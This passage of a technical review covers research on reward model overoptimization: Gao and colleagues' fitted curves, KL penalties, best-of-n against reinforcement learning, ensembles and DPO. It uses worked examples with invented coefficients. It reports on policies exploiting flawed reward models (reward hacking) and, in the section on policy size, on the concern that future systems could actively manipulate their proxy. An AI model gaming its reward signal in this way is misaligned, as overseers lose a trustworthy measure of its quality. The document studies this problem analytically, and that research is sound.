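With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, a best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The peak height is 0.75 standard deviations of the gold scores. The curve then falls as steeply as it rose and returns to the initial policy's level at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt.

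A reinforcement learning curve with an α of 1 and a β of 0.4 peaks at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a height of about 1.79. It then falls more slowly than it rose, returning to its starting level at about 148 nats. These coefficients were chosen to give convenient numbers, so the two examples don't show which method works better. In the actual experiments, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

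Gao and colleagues plotted the peak best-of-n scores that their formula predicts for reward models of different sizes, but the caption gives the maximum score as α/(2β), which is the value of d at the peak. The maximum score is actually α²/(4β). In the example above, the caption's formula would give a score of 2.5 instead of 0.75. The ICML version has the same caption. The error may be confined to the caption.

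The formulas also give the gain lost by stopping optimization before or after the peak. Under each formula, stopping at a given multiple of the peak distance loses the same share of the peak gain for every α and β.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
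| The peak itself | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A developer who stops at half the KL divergence where the gain peaks loses less than a tenth of that gain with either method. Overshooting the peak loses more, and it is much easier to do with reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so reaching four times the peak's KL divergence would take only about twice as much training as reaching the peak.

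### How the researchers chose the formulas

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by experimenting with all their curves for different reward model sizes and amounts of data, rather than deriving them from a theory.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, and so does the predicted gain per unit of distance from the initial policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain per unit of d is 1.0 at d = 1, 1.9 at d = 0.1 and 2.8 at d = 0.01.

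This conflicts with Bai and colleagues' argument about small changes to a policy. Aouad and colleagues later proved a limit for a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible responses follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than √2, or about 1.41, per unit of d. The example curve exceeds this limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.13 nats. Even best-of-2 produces more divergence than that, so the flaw matters little for deciding when to stop training.

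The flaw does change what α means, however. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start of the curve. The reinforcement learning formula has no finite starting slope. There, α is the gold reward at d = 1, when the policy has moved one nat from its starting point, because log 1 is zero.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues describe two alternatives with a finite slope at the origin. One replaced log d with log(1 + d), which gave a starting slope of α but extrapolated substantially worse. The other would have replaced the 1 with a constant fitted to the data, adding a third coefficient.

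The other alternative was a power law, R(d) = d · (α − β·d^γ), which also has a third coefficient, γ. The best fits gave small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ·log d. This makes the power law almost the same as the logarithmic formula, so using the logarithm removed a coefficient and changed the curve little. For example, a power law with γ = 0.05, α = 9 and β = 8 peaks at 1.70, close to the 1.79 of the logarithmic example. Its starting slope is 9, which is finite but still far steeper than the rest of the curve.

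The best-of-n formula is the same power law with a γ of 1, so the two methods' curves belong to one family and differ in how fast the gain per unit of d falls. The paper does not explain why γ should be 1 for best-of-n and close to 0 for reinforcement learning.

The shape of the curves may not depend on measuring optimization by KL divergence. A reader of the forum announcement asked whether the graphs would look similar with the entropy of the policy's output, a measure of its variety, on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues didn't have the data available, but they expected a somewhat similar, noisier graph that the formula would fit less well, because entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training but fluctuates more than KL divergence.

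### A prediction made in advance

A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many smooth curves that rise and then fall, so a good fit to existing data is weak evidence for it. Predicting new data is a harder test.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when their data went only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the new scores with curves fitted only to the earlier data. They called this "a true advance prediction" and reported that it was accurate. They show the comparison as a graph and give no numerical measure of the error.

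Extending the test from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 raises d, the variable in the formula, only from 2.4 to 3.2, but this is enough to distinguish formulas that fit the earlier data almost equally well. In the best-of-n example, α is 0.6 and β is 0.12. A logarithmic formula with an α of 0.465 and a β of 0.176 gives the same scores as the best-of-n formula at n = 4 and n = 1,000, and stays within 0.05 of it in between. At n = 60,000, the best-of-n formula gives a score of 0.70, already past its peak, while the logarithmic one gives 0.83 and is still rising. An experimenter could easily detect this difference of 0.13 by averaging over enough prompts.

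The prediction concerned more optimization in the same setting, with the same gold model and kind of prompts, so it isn't evidence that the formula holds in other settings. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they saw "visually similar results" in the WebGPT setting, but they didn't publish curves or fits for it.

The reinforcement learning formula had no equivalent test. Gao and colleagues chose it after they had seen the entire dataset, according to a caption in the ICML version. They then fitted α and β to the low-KL part of each curve and checked how well the formula predicted the rest. This tests whether the early part of a training run is enough to estimate the two coefficients. It is much weaker evidence for the formula itself, because the researchers already knew the shape it had to match. They had also rejected log(1 + d) because it extrapolated badly, so they had already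 used extrapolation to choose the formula they were checking.

The formula has since fitted data that was not used to derive it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The quadratic was a fairly weak comparison, since it can't reproduce an early rise that follows the square root of the KL divergence. The result supports using d on the horizontal axis more strongly than it supports the logarithm.

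### Proxy scores resisted fitting

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Under best-of-n, its plot against d looked straight but curved slightly downward, and a straight line fitted it badly. With both methods, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had found, but with a bend at low KL divergence. Some runs with very small reward models or very little data didn't follow this pattern.

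Fitting the gold reward's formulas to the proxy reward gave much smaller values of β for best-of-n, as expected for a score that keeps rising. When extrapolated to higher KL divergences, these fits consistently underestimated the proxy reward for both methods. The researchers had less confidence in them than in the fits for the gold reward.

Under best-of-n, the proxy curve depends only on how the proxy's scores are distributed among the initial policy's responses. The curve is almost straight if the scores are normally distributed, and it bends downward if very high scores are rarer than a normal distribution implies. Reward models probably differ in how their highest scores are distributed, which may be why no single formula worked for all of them.

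Without a formula for the proxy reward, a developer has to estimate α and β from gold scores on at least part of the curve. If the gold standard is human judgment, the developer has to pay for those judgments and then rely on the gold reward formula to predict the rest of the curve.

### Larger reward models

The coefficients became more useful when Gao and colleagues compared them across reward models of different sizes. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, meaning that each tenfold increase in size changed a coefficient by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the researchers fixed it at a single value and used β alone to account for the differences between sizes. With α fixed, β fell along a smooth curve as the reward model grew.

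Earlier work had shown that larger reward models predicted held-out human choices better, but it had not shown whether they would let a policy train for longer before quality fell. The fitted curves show that they do, at least when the gold model is used to measure quality. With α held constant, a smaller β makes the reinforcement learning curve peak later and higher. The next table gives the peaks for four invented values of β, with α fixed at 1.

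| β | KL divergence at the peak | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12 nats | 1.53 |
| 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.24 |
| 0.30 | 106 nats | 3.09 |

Reducing β by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30, doubles the peak reward and multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by nine. The peak's position is so sensitive to β because β appears in an exponent, and this sensitivity makes the position hard to predict. If someone estimates β as 0.40 and the true value is 0.38, the peak is at 26 nats instead of the predicted 20, although its height is only 8% greater than predicted.

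Such an error makes little difference because the curve is so flat near its peak. By these formulas, a developer who stops at 20 nats when the peak is at 26 still gets about 99% of the gain possible with that reward model.

Gao and colleagues used the trends to predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes. Predictions far beyond the sizes they tested would be risky, because β would eventually reach zero if it kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. With β at zero, the gold reward would never peak, and with β below zero, it would rise faster and faster as the policy moved away from its starting point. Either the trend flattens before β reaches zero or the formula stops working.

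Policy size also affected the curves, though less strongly. Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, too few to fit a trend.

### More comparisons

More training data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with reward model size. Gao and colleagues plotted α and β for best-of-n against the number of comparisons but gave no formula. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one in which the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

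The clearest result was a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance on held-out comparisons, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above the threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Larger reward models did not need substantially less data than smaller ones to pass the threshold. This is surprising because larger language models often need fewer examples to learn a task. In a footnote to the October 2022 version, Gao and colleagues wrote that the result contradicted some other internal findings and might be an artifact of their set-up. The ICML version keeps the warning about an artifact but omits the internal findings.

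The threshold could have arisen simply because reward models trained on less data had too few updates to adapt to their new task. Each update used 64 comparisons, so 2,000 comparisons allowed only about 31 updates. To check, the researchers trained some reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which gave them as many updates as models trained once on 8,000 different comparisons.

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. A model that is 56% confident in every answer and right 56% of the time has a loss of about 0.686. A loss of 0.655 corresponds to about 64%.

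Repeating the data had no effect on the gold score after optimization, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. The reward models near the threshold were therefore limited by the amount of distinct data rather than the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues chose amounts of data on either side of the threshold for this test, so it doesn't show whether repetition would help a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

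The threshold is probably higher for human labels, which are less consistent than the gold model's. Even so, the summarization and WebGPT projects had used far more than 2,000 human comparisons.

### Held-out loss as a shortcut

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was large and trained on little data while the other was small and trained on a lot.

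If this is true, a developer could compare reward models before training any policy. The developer could also decide whether to double the comparisons or the parameters, a question on which the summarization and WebGPT results had differed. Whichever lowered the loss more for the same money would also allow more optimization.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers plotted reward model loss against best-of-1,000 score for many combinations of model size and data. Most points were averages over several training runs with different random seeds. The researchers described the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

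This caution is reasonable because best-of-1,000 is only about 6 nats, and the researchers did not report the same comparison for reinforcement learning, which takes the policy further from the text the reward model was trained on. A score at one value of n also doesn't show where the curve peaks. Two reward models could score equally well at 6 nats even if one was still improving and the other was already declining. Held-out loss can also hide rare, badly overrated responses like those Cobbe and colleagues suspected in their mathematics experiment.

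### Two kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpreted α and β as measures of two of the four Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant had described. In the regressional kind, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score x has an expected gold reward of x · V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise), where V_gold and V_noise are their variances. When the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each additional point of proxy reward brings an expected 0.75 points of gold reward. The researchers therefore took the difference between the proxy reward's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Such noise alone can't make the gold reward fall, because the fraction is always positive, but the measured curves did fall. They attributed β mainly to the extremal kind, in which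 optimization produces responses unlike the training data and the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length in answers that are already too long. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

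One reader of the forum announcement doubted that Goodhart effects could be separated this neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that at least some regressional Goodhart could be separated when the noise meets the assumptions of their proof, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

The fits give further reasons to doubt this reading of α. It requires a well-defined slope for the proxy reward, and a straight line did not fit the proxy reward well. For reinforcement learning, the result also depends on the unit of KL divergence. Suppose that, with KL divergence in nats, the proxy reward rises by 1.5 per unit of d, while the gold reward has an α of 1 and a β of 0.4. The difference between the proxy slope and α is then 0.5. Measuring the KL divergence in bits, refitting the same curve and converting the answer back gives 0.43. Changing the unit therefore moves part of what counted as regressional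 Goodhart into the other term, even though the policy and its scores are the same.

The curves also can't show that every imperfect reward model leads to a rise and then a fall. Both formulas always produce a peak when α and β are positive, so they describe what these proxies did without explaining why. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n with it never lowers the average quality of responses. Other kinds of error can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

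In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues kept their interpretation of α in terms of regressional Goodhart and the argument about noise, but dropped the passage that attributed β to extremal Goodhart.

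## Early beliefs tested in the same experiments

Before October 2022, most claims about how to limit overoptimization were one-sentence explanations of a design choice, such as adding a penalty or preferring one method to another. Gao and colleagues could obtain gold scores easily enough to run experiments on four of the five claims below. For the fifth, that fresh labels help, they only worked out what their formula predicts.

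### What a KL penalty does to the gold reward

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty keeps the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues gave much the same reason a year later. A penalty limits how far the policy moves almost by construction, but experiments were needed to test whether a penalized policy is any better than an unpenalized one that has moved equally far.

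Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters with different penalty coefficients, using a proxy of the same size. All the policies followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger coefficient only made them settle at an earlier point on it. The researchers called this "akin to early stopping", because a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence.

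A rough calculation shows why a penalized run settles. Suppose the proxy reward rises in a straight line with slope s when plotted against d. Since d² is the KL divergence, the penalty costs β_KL·d² on average, and training maximizes

s·d − β_KL·d².

This is largest at d = s/(2β_KL), where the KL divergence is s²/(4β_KL²), so halving the coefficient should quadruple the KL divergence. The three rm3 policies in Stiennon's appendix come fairly close to this. Halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence fivefold, and the three policies imply similar slopes of 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44.

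The same calculation shows that the gold reward depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, with an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. If the proxy reward has a slope of 1.5, a coefficient of 0.30 stops the policy at about 6 nats, with a gold reward of 1.58. A coefficient of 0.10 lets the policy reach 56 nats, well past the peak, and the gold reward falls to 1.46. The best coefficient is about 0.167, but finding it requires knowing where the peak is, and a developer who knew that could stop training there instead.

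At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. The difference in proxy scores is unsurprising, because without a penalty the training objective does not discourage changes that increase KL divergence without changing the proxy score.

Suppose that at 20 nats the proxy score is 2.2 without a penalty and 2.6 with one, while the gold reward is 1.8 in both cases. The penalty has doubled the gap between proxy and gold from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer comparing the two policies by proxy score would choose the penalized one and expect it to be better, though its gold reward is the same. Comparing the policies at the same proxy score can also mislead. The penalized policy reaches 2.2 before 20 nats, so if both policies are still short of the peak in gold reward, it has the lower gold reward.

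Gao and colleagues warned that they had "seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings chosen before training. They did not say which settings mattered or how the result changed. They also tested only one combination of policy and proxy sizes.

PPO's limit on each update further complicates the result. It restrains movement away from a recent version of the policy, whereas the explicit KL penalty restrains movement away from the initial one. Every run included this limit, so the experiment tested the KL penalty only as an additional restraint. An algorithm without such a limit might benefit more from the penalty.

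The experiment did not test the other early reasons for the KL penalty, which were to keep text coherent and to encourage exploration. However, policies trained without the penalty improved substantially before they declined, so useful training did not require it in that setting. As of 2022, the evidence supported using a KL penalty to stop a policy from drifting too far from the initial policy, but not to get a better policy at a given distance.

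### Counting nats across methods

In its April 2022 post, OpenAI wrote that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done", but cautioned that not all nats are equal. Still, Stiennon's formula had made it easy to plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis and to read a point further right as more optimization.

In the gold model experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to bring it down again.

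Gao and colleagues attributed this difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, while PPO's changes build on one another. Doubling n adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. In PPO training without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run that has reached 20 nats takes it to about 80.

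OpenAI estimated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to reach the 10 nats typical of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic is correct, but the two policies would not be equally optimized. Judged by how far the gold reward has risen or fallen, best-of-60,000 is much further along its curve than a PPO policy at 10 nats.

The proxy score is an alternative measure, since both methods are designed to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward for proxies of several sizes, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues had mentioned a similar result in an appendix.

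The proxy score also has drawbacks as a measure of optimization. Scores from different proxies are comparable only after recalibration, which a developer without a gold model would have to base on human choices. The relation between proxy score and gold reward also varies, even within reinforcement learning. At the same KL divergence, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy score than the unpenalized runs but the same gold reward.

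The experiments supported a narrower form of the belief. Within one method, KL divergence gave smooth curves and consistent peaks, so it remained useful for comparing different PPO runs or different values of n.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues had found that labelers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers by a wider margin than its reinforcement learning answers. OpenAI's post cited this result as a sign that best-of-n can compete with more advanced methods, although it requires more computation for every answer.

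In the gold model experiment, reinforcement learning at first had to raise the proxy score further than best-of-n did to reach the same gold reward. With more optimization, it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold reward.

These results are compatible with WebGPT's. Best-of-64 is a small amount of optimization, in the range where best-of-n gets more gold reward for each point of proxy reward. The WebGPT team also stopped reinforcement learning early, so their policy may have ended training before it would have overtaken best-of-n. The difference in results could also come from the tasks, since answering an InstructGPT prompt involves no web search and extra attempts therefore help less than they did for WebGPT.

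Nakano and colleagues had also suggested that their reward model was more robust to best-of-n because most of its training answers came from behavior cloning and best-of-n policies. The proxies in the gold model experiment were not trained on any text produced by reinforcement learning. Their unfamiliarity with this text may have contributed to reinforcement learning's poor start, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

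A higher peak also doesn't determine which method a developer should use. In the invented best-of-n example from the previous section, the peak comes at about 1,400 responses per prompt, but best-of-64 already achieves 92% of the peak gain. Someone with few prompts may prefer to generate 64 responses to each and skip the training. With millions of prompts, training a policy once is easier to justify, because each prompt then needs only one response.

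Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings, and a better-tuned run might have peaked higher still or started with a smaller gap. The gold model may also have scored one method's responses more reliably than the other's. Best-of-n returns text that the initial policy could plausibly have written, while a PPO policy may write text as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the proxy. If the gold model scored some of that text too high, PPO's higher peak would be partly due to scoring error. People did not judge the responses at either peak, so the experiment can't rule this out.

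For WebGPT, adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n had brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. Gao and colleagues studied the two methods separately and did not report results for the combination.

### A policy five times as large

One might expect a more capable policy to find a reward model's mistakes sooner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had recently reported evidence for this from reinforcement learning outside language. They studied nine pairings of an environment with a misspecified reward and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing model size. They also varied the number of training steps and what the agents could observe and do. More capable agents tended to get a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

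The change was abrupt on four of the nine pairings. Past some threshold of capability, the proxy reward rose quickly, the true reward dropped, and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. The failure occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not predict every failure.

Gao and colleagues also expected a larger policy to overoptimize much faster. To test this, they optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy.

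The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better responses and gained less from optimization, most clearly with best-of-n. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. The larger policy did not reach that peak in fewer steps, and after the same number of training steps it had moved less far from its starting point than the smaller policy.

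Both policies were at least 100 times the size of the proxy reward model. If policies get better at exploiting a reward model once they are larger than it, both may already have been past that point. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, larger than one policy and smaller than the other. The results were similar, which makes this explanation less likely.

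The result also fits the split-data test by Bai and colleagues, in which policies of various sizes had shown a similar pattern.

Gao and colleagues offered a tentative explanation based on work by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, who treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference. Ziegler's formula for the optimal policy fits this view because it reweights the initial policy's probabilities by reward. The initial policy is the prior, or starting estimate of which responses are good, and the reward model supplies the evidence that updates it. A larger policy has learned a better prior from the human demonstrations, but it is updated on the same evidence, including the reward model's mistakes. It would therefore start with a higher gold reward and have a similar gap between proxy and gold after training.

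The formula assumes a KL penalty, which the main runs did not have. The researchers argued that this made no difference in their setting because the penalty had acted like early stopping. It did so for the gold reward, but it also widened the gap between proxy and gold, and that gap is one of the two things the hypothesis has to explain. The hypothesis is plausible, but the penalty experiment supports it less than the researchers suggested.

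The test's main weakness is that it covered only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which are just a factor of five apart. Two sizes can't show a trend, let alone reveal a threshold like those in Pan's environments. The curves could look exactly as they did even if policies begin to exploit reward models much more effectively at some size above 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and raised a related concern about adversarial Goodhart, another of the four Goodhart effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which they described as a policy actively manipulating the proxy. They thought their models were not capable enough to do this, but that future systems might be, and that the fitted curves might then no longer hold. The experiment gave no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model sooner, but it tested only two policy sizes.

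### The predicted gain from fresh labels

By 2022, several teams had concluded that it helps to collect new labels as the policy changes. The Atari researchers recommended this after their frozen reward models failed, and Ziegler's labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained with online labels.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave the new policies to crowdworkers, whose choices were used to train the next reward model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher. The new comparisons also included more high-quality responses, which had been scarce in the earlier data. Weekly collection enlarges the dataset as well as refreshing it, so the team also ran experiments with the dataset size fixed.

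Gao and colleagues agreed that fresh labels were preferable, citing Bai's paper, and used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much they should help. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. The policy moves d/k in each round. If each round follows the fitted curve from its beginning, its gain is

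(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds cancels the factor of 1/k in front. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total is

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

A single round would give d · (α − β·log d), so the predicted benefit of dividing the training into k rounds is

β·d·log k.

With an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, one round of training peaks at d = 4.48, with a gold reward of 1.79. Splitting the same distance into four rounds of 1.12 gains 1.07 per round, for a total of 4.28. The formula gives the same total, because 0.4 × 4.48 × log 4 is 2.49, and 1.79 + 2.49 = 4.28. The policy ends 20 nats from its starting point in both cases, but four rounds more than double its gold reward.

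The whole benefit comes from β, which measures how much the gold curve bends, because each new reward model returns the policy to the steep early part of a curve. A developer whose reward model has a small β therefore has less to gain. With a β of 0.3 and the same distance, four rounds would add 1.86 instead of 2.49. Fresh labels don't reduce losses already included in α, such as those from random noise in the proxy's scores.

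This calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that α and β are the same in every round, so each new reward model scores the current policy's responses as accurately as the original scored the initial policy's. This may require a full set of new labels each round, or four sets in the example. The formula does not show whether training one better reward model on all four sets would achieve more. For a single reward model to reach a gold reward of 4.28 with the same α, β would have to fall from 0.40 to about 0.26, and the policy would have to move about 260 nats.

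With human labelers, α and β might also get worse from round to round. Better responses are harder to choose between, as they were for Stiennon's labelers, so a reward model may learn less from the same number of labels.

The second assumption is that distances add up when measured in d. The evidence was that KL divergence grew with the square of the number of steps in unpenalized runs, so d grew steadily. That would happen if the policy kept moving in much the same direction, but each of those runs used one reward model throughout. A new reward model might correct the previous one's mistakes and send the policy in another direction. In a geometric analogy, if each round moved the policy a distance of 1.12 at right angles to the other rounds, four rounds would take it only 2.24 from its starting point, for a KL divergence of 5 nats instead of 20. The predicted relation between reward and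 KL divergence would then be wrong even if every round improved the policy as expected.

The formula also can't hold for every number of rounds. At a fixed distance, log k grows without limit, so the formula predicts that a developer could reach any gold reward by making the rounds short enough. This happens because the formula's slope is infinite at the origin. In the example, the prediction for 13 or more rounds exceeds the limit of √2 per unit of d that Aouad and colleagues later proved for normally distributed gold scores. Gao and colleagues expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds and below some minimum distance, but did not know where.

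The 2022 study derived the β·d·log k prediction by calculation but did not test it by training a policy through repeated rounds, which it listed as future work. Earlier experiments with human labels suggested that collecting fresh labels helps, but they had not measured whether the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### The 2022 verdicts

The gold model experiment also supported two other early beliefs. Stiennon and colleagues had published a single graph, based on human judgments, in which quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. The experiment reproduced this pattern with many reward models and both optimization methods. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust, and the fitted curves supported this for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All the conclusions below rely on a reward model's scores as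 the measure of quality.

| Belief before October 2022 | Held by | Verdict in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises, then falls, as optimization increases | Stiennon and colleagues | Confirmed for best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
| Larger reward models withstand more optimization | Bai and colleagues | Supported |
| A KL penalty protects against overoptimization | Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues | No better than early stopping; may depend on training settings |
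| KL divergence measures the amount of optimization | OpenAI, with reservations | Useful within one method, misleading between methods |
| Best-of-n rivals or beats reinforcement learning | Nakano and colleagues | Better at first, but reinforcement learning peaks higher |
| A larger policy exploits the reward model sooner | Pan and colleagues, for agents outside language | Not observed, but only two sizes tested |
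| Fresh labels between rounds help | Ziegler and colleagues, Bai and colleagues | Gain of β·d·log k calculated, not tested |

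## Repeat experiments and mathematical explanations since 2023

Gao and colleagues ran their experiment on OpenAI models that outsiders could not download, so nobody else could repeat it exactly. Since 2023, other groups have rebuilt it with open models, changed parts of it, and proved theorems about the curves. Nearly all of them still used a large model instead of human judges, so their results have the same limitation as the 2022 study.

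### Open models and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the open Pythia language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was trained on human preferences and had 7 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's gold model.

Coste and colleagues found that the gold reward again rose and then fell under PPO. Under best-of-n, it changed with the proxy's size and training data much as it had in 2022. They called this a qualitative reproduction and did not fit the two formulas, so they did not measure α or β.

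The fall was harder to reproduce with best-of-n. With clean labels, the researchers found it difficult to see any overoptimization up to their largest n of 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, and matching the 2022 study's n of 60,000 would have taken over 3,000 GPU-hours. Instead of increasing n, they randomly mislabeled 25% of the comparisons for the best-of-n graphs, a rate based on how often human annotators disagree. People disagree mostly about responses of similar quality, whereas random mislabeling also affects pairs where one response is plainly better. The graphs therefore show that label noise can make the fall start at a smaller n, but not how much earlier it would start with human noise.

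The positions of the PPO peaks aren't comparable with those from 2022 either. The usual way to estimate KL divergence from samples is to average the log probability ratio, but this estimate is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of the log ratio. The two estimates agree for small changes to a policy but not for large ones. If every response the policy wrote had become e²⁰ times as likely, the usual estimate would be 20 nats, and theirs would be 200 if they applied it to whole responses.

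They mainly wanted to find a remedy. They trained five copies of each proxy on the same comparisons, with different random starting values in the last layer and a different order of data, and tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five copies score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and all score another response 1.3. The first response has the higher mean, 1.6, because one copy scores it far too high. But its lowest score is 0.9, and subtracting half the variance reduces its mean to 0.99, so the second response ranks higher under both of the more cautious methods.

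With either cautious rule, best-of-n showed no overoptimization at any n tested. PPO still overoptimized without a KL penalty, though less than before, and a penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. With a single proxy and noisy labels, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. These results are compatible with the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. The ensemble may improve the curve of gold reward against KL distance, so that a weak penalty can stop the policy at a good point.

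An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share, and these five were trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

By 2024, many developers had replaced reinforcement learning with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used, and solves it for the reward:

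r(x, y) = β_KL · log[ π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore substitute this expression into the reward model's loss and train the policy directly to predict the labelers' choices, so that the policy serves as its own reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, with Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty coefficients. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries, and the policies' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

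These policies learned only from a fixed set of comparisons and never received a score for their own responses, so the usual explanation for the fall in win rate, that the policy produces text unfamiliar to the reward model, does not directly apply. Correcting for length changed how much win rate a policy gained for a given KL divergence, but the win rate still fell, so length was not the whole cause.

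The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic in d. The 2022 best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, so this experiment could not distinguish between the two 2022 formulas.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula in September 2026 in which the peak gold reward grows linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

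They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To evaluate each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

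The researchers also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 responses with the optimal-policy formula. To make the noisy labels, they sampled each choice from the probability implied by the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The next table gives R², the share of the variation that the √(log M) formula accounts for.

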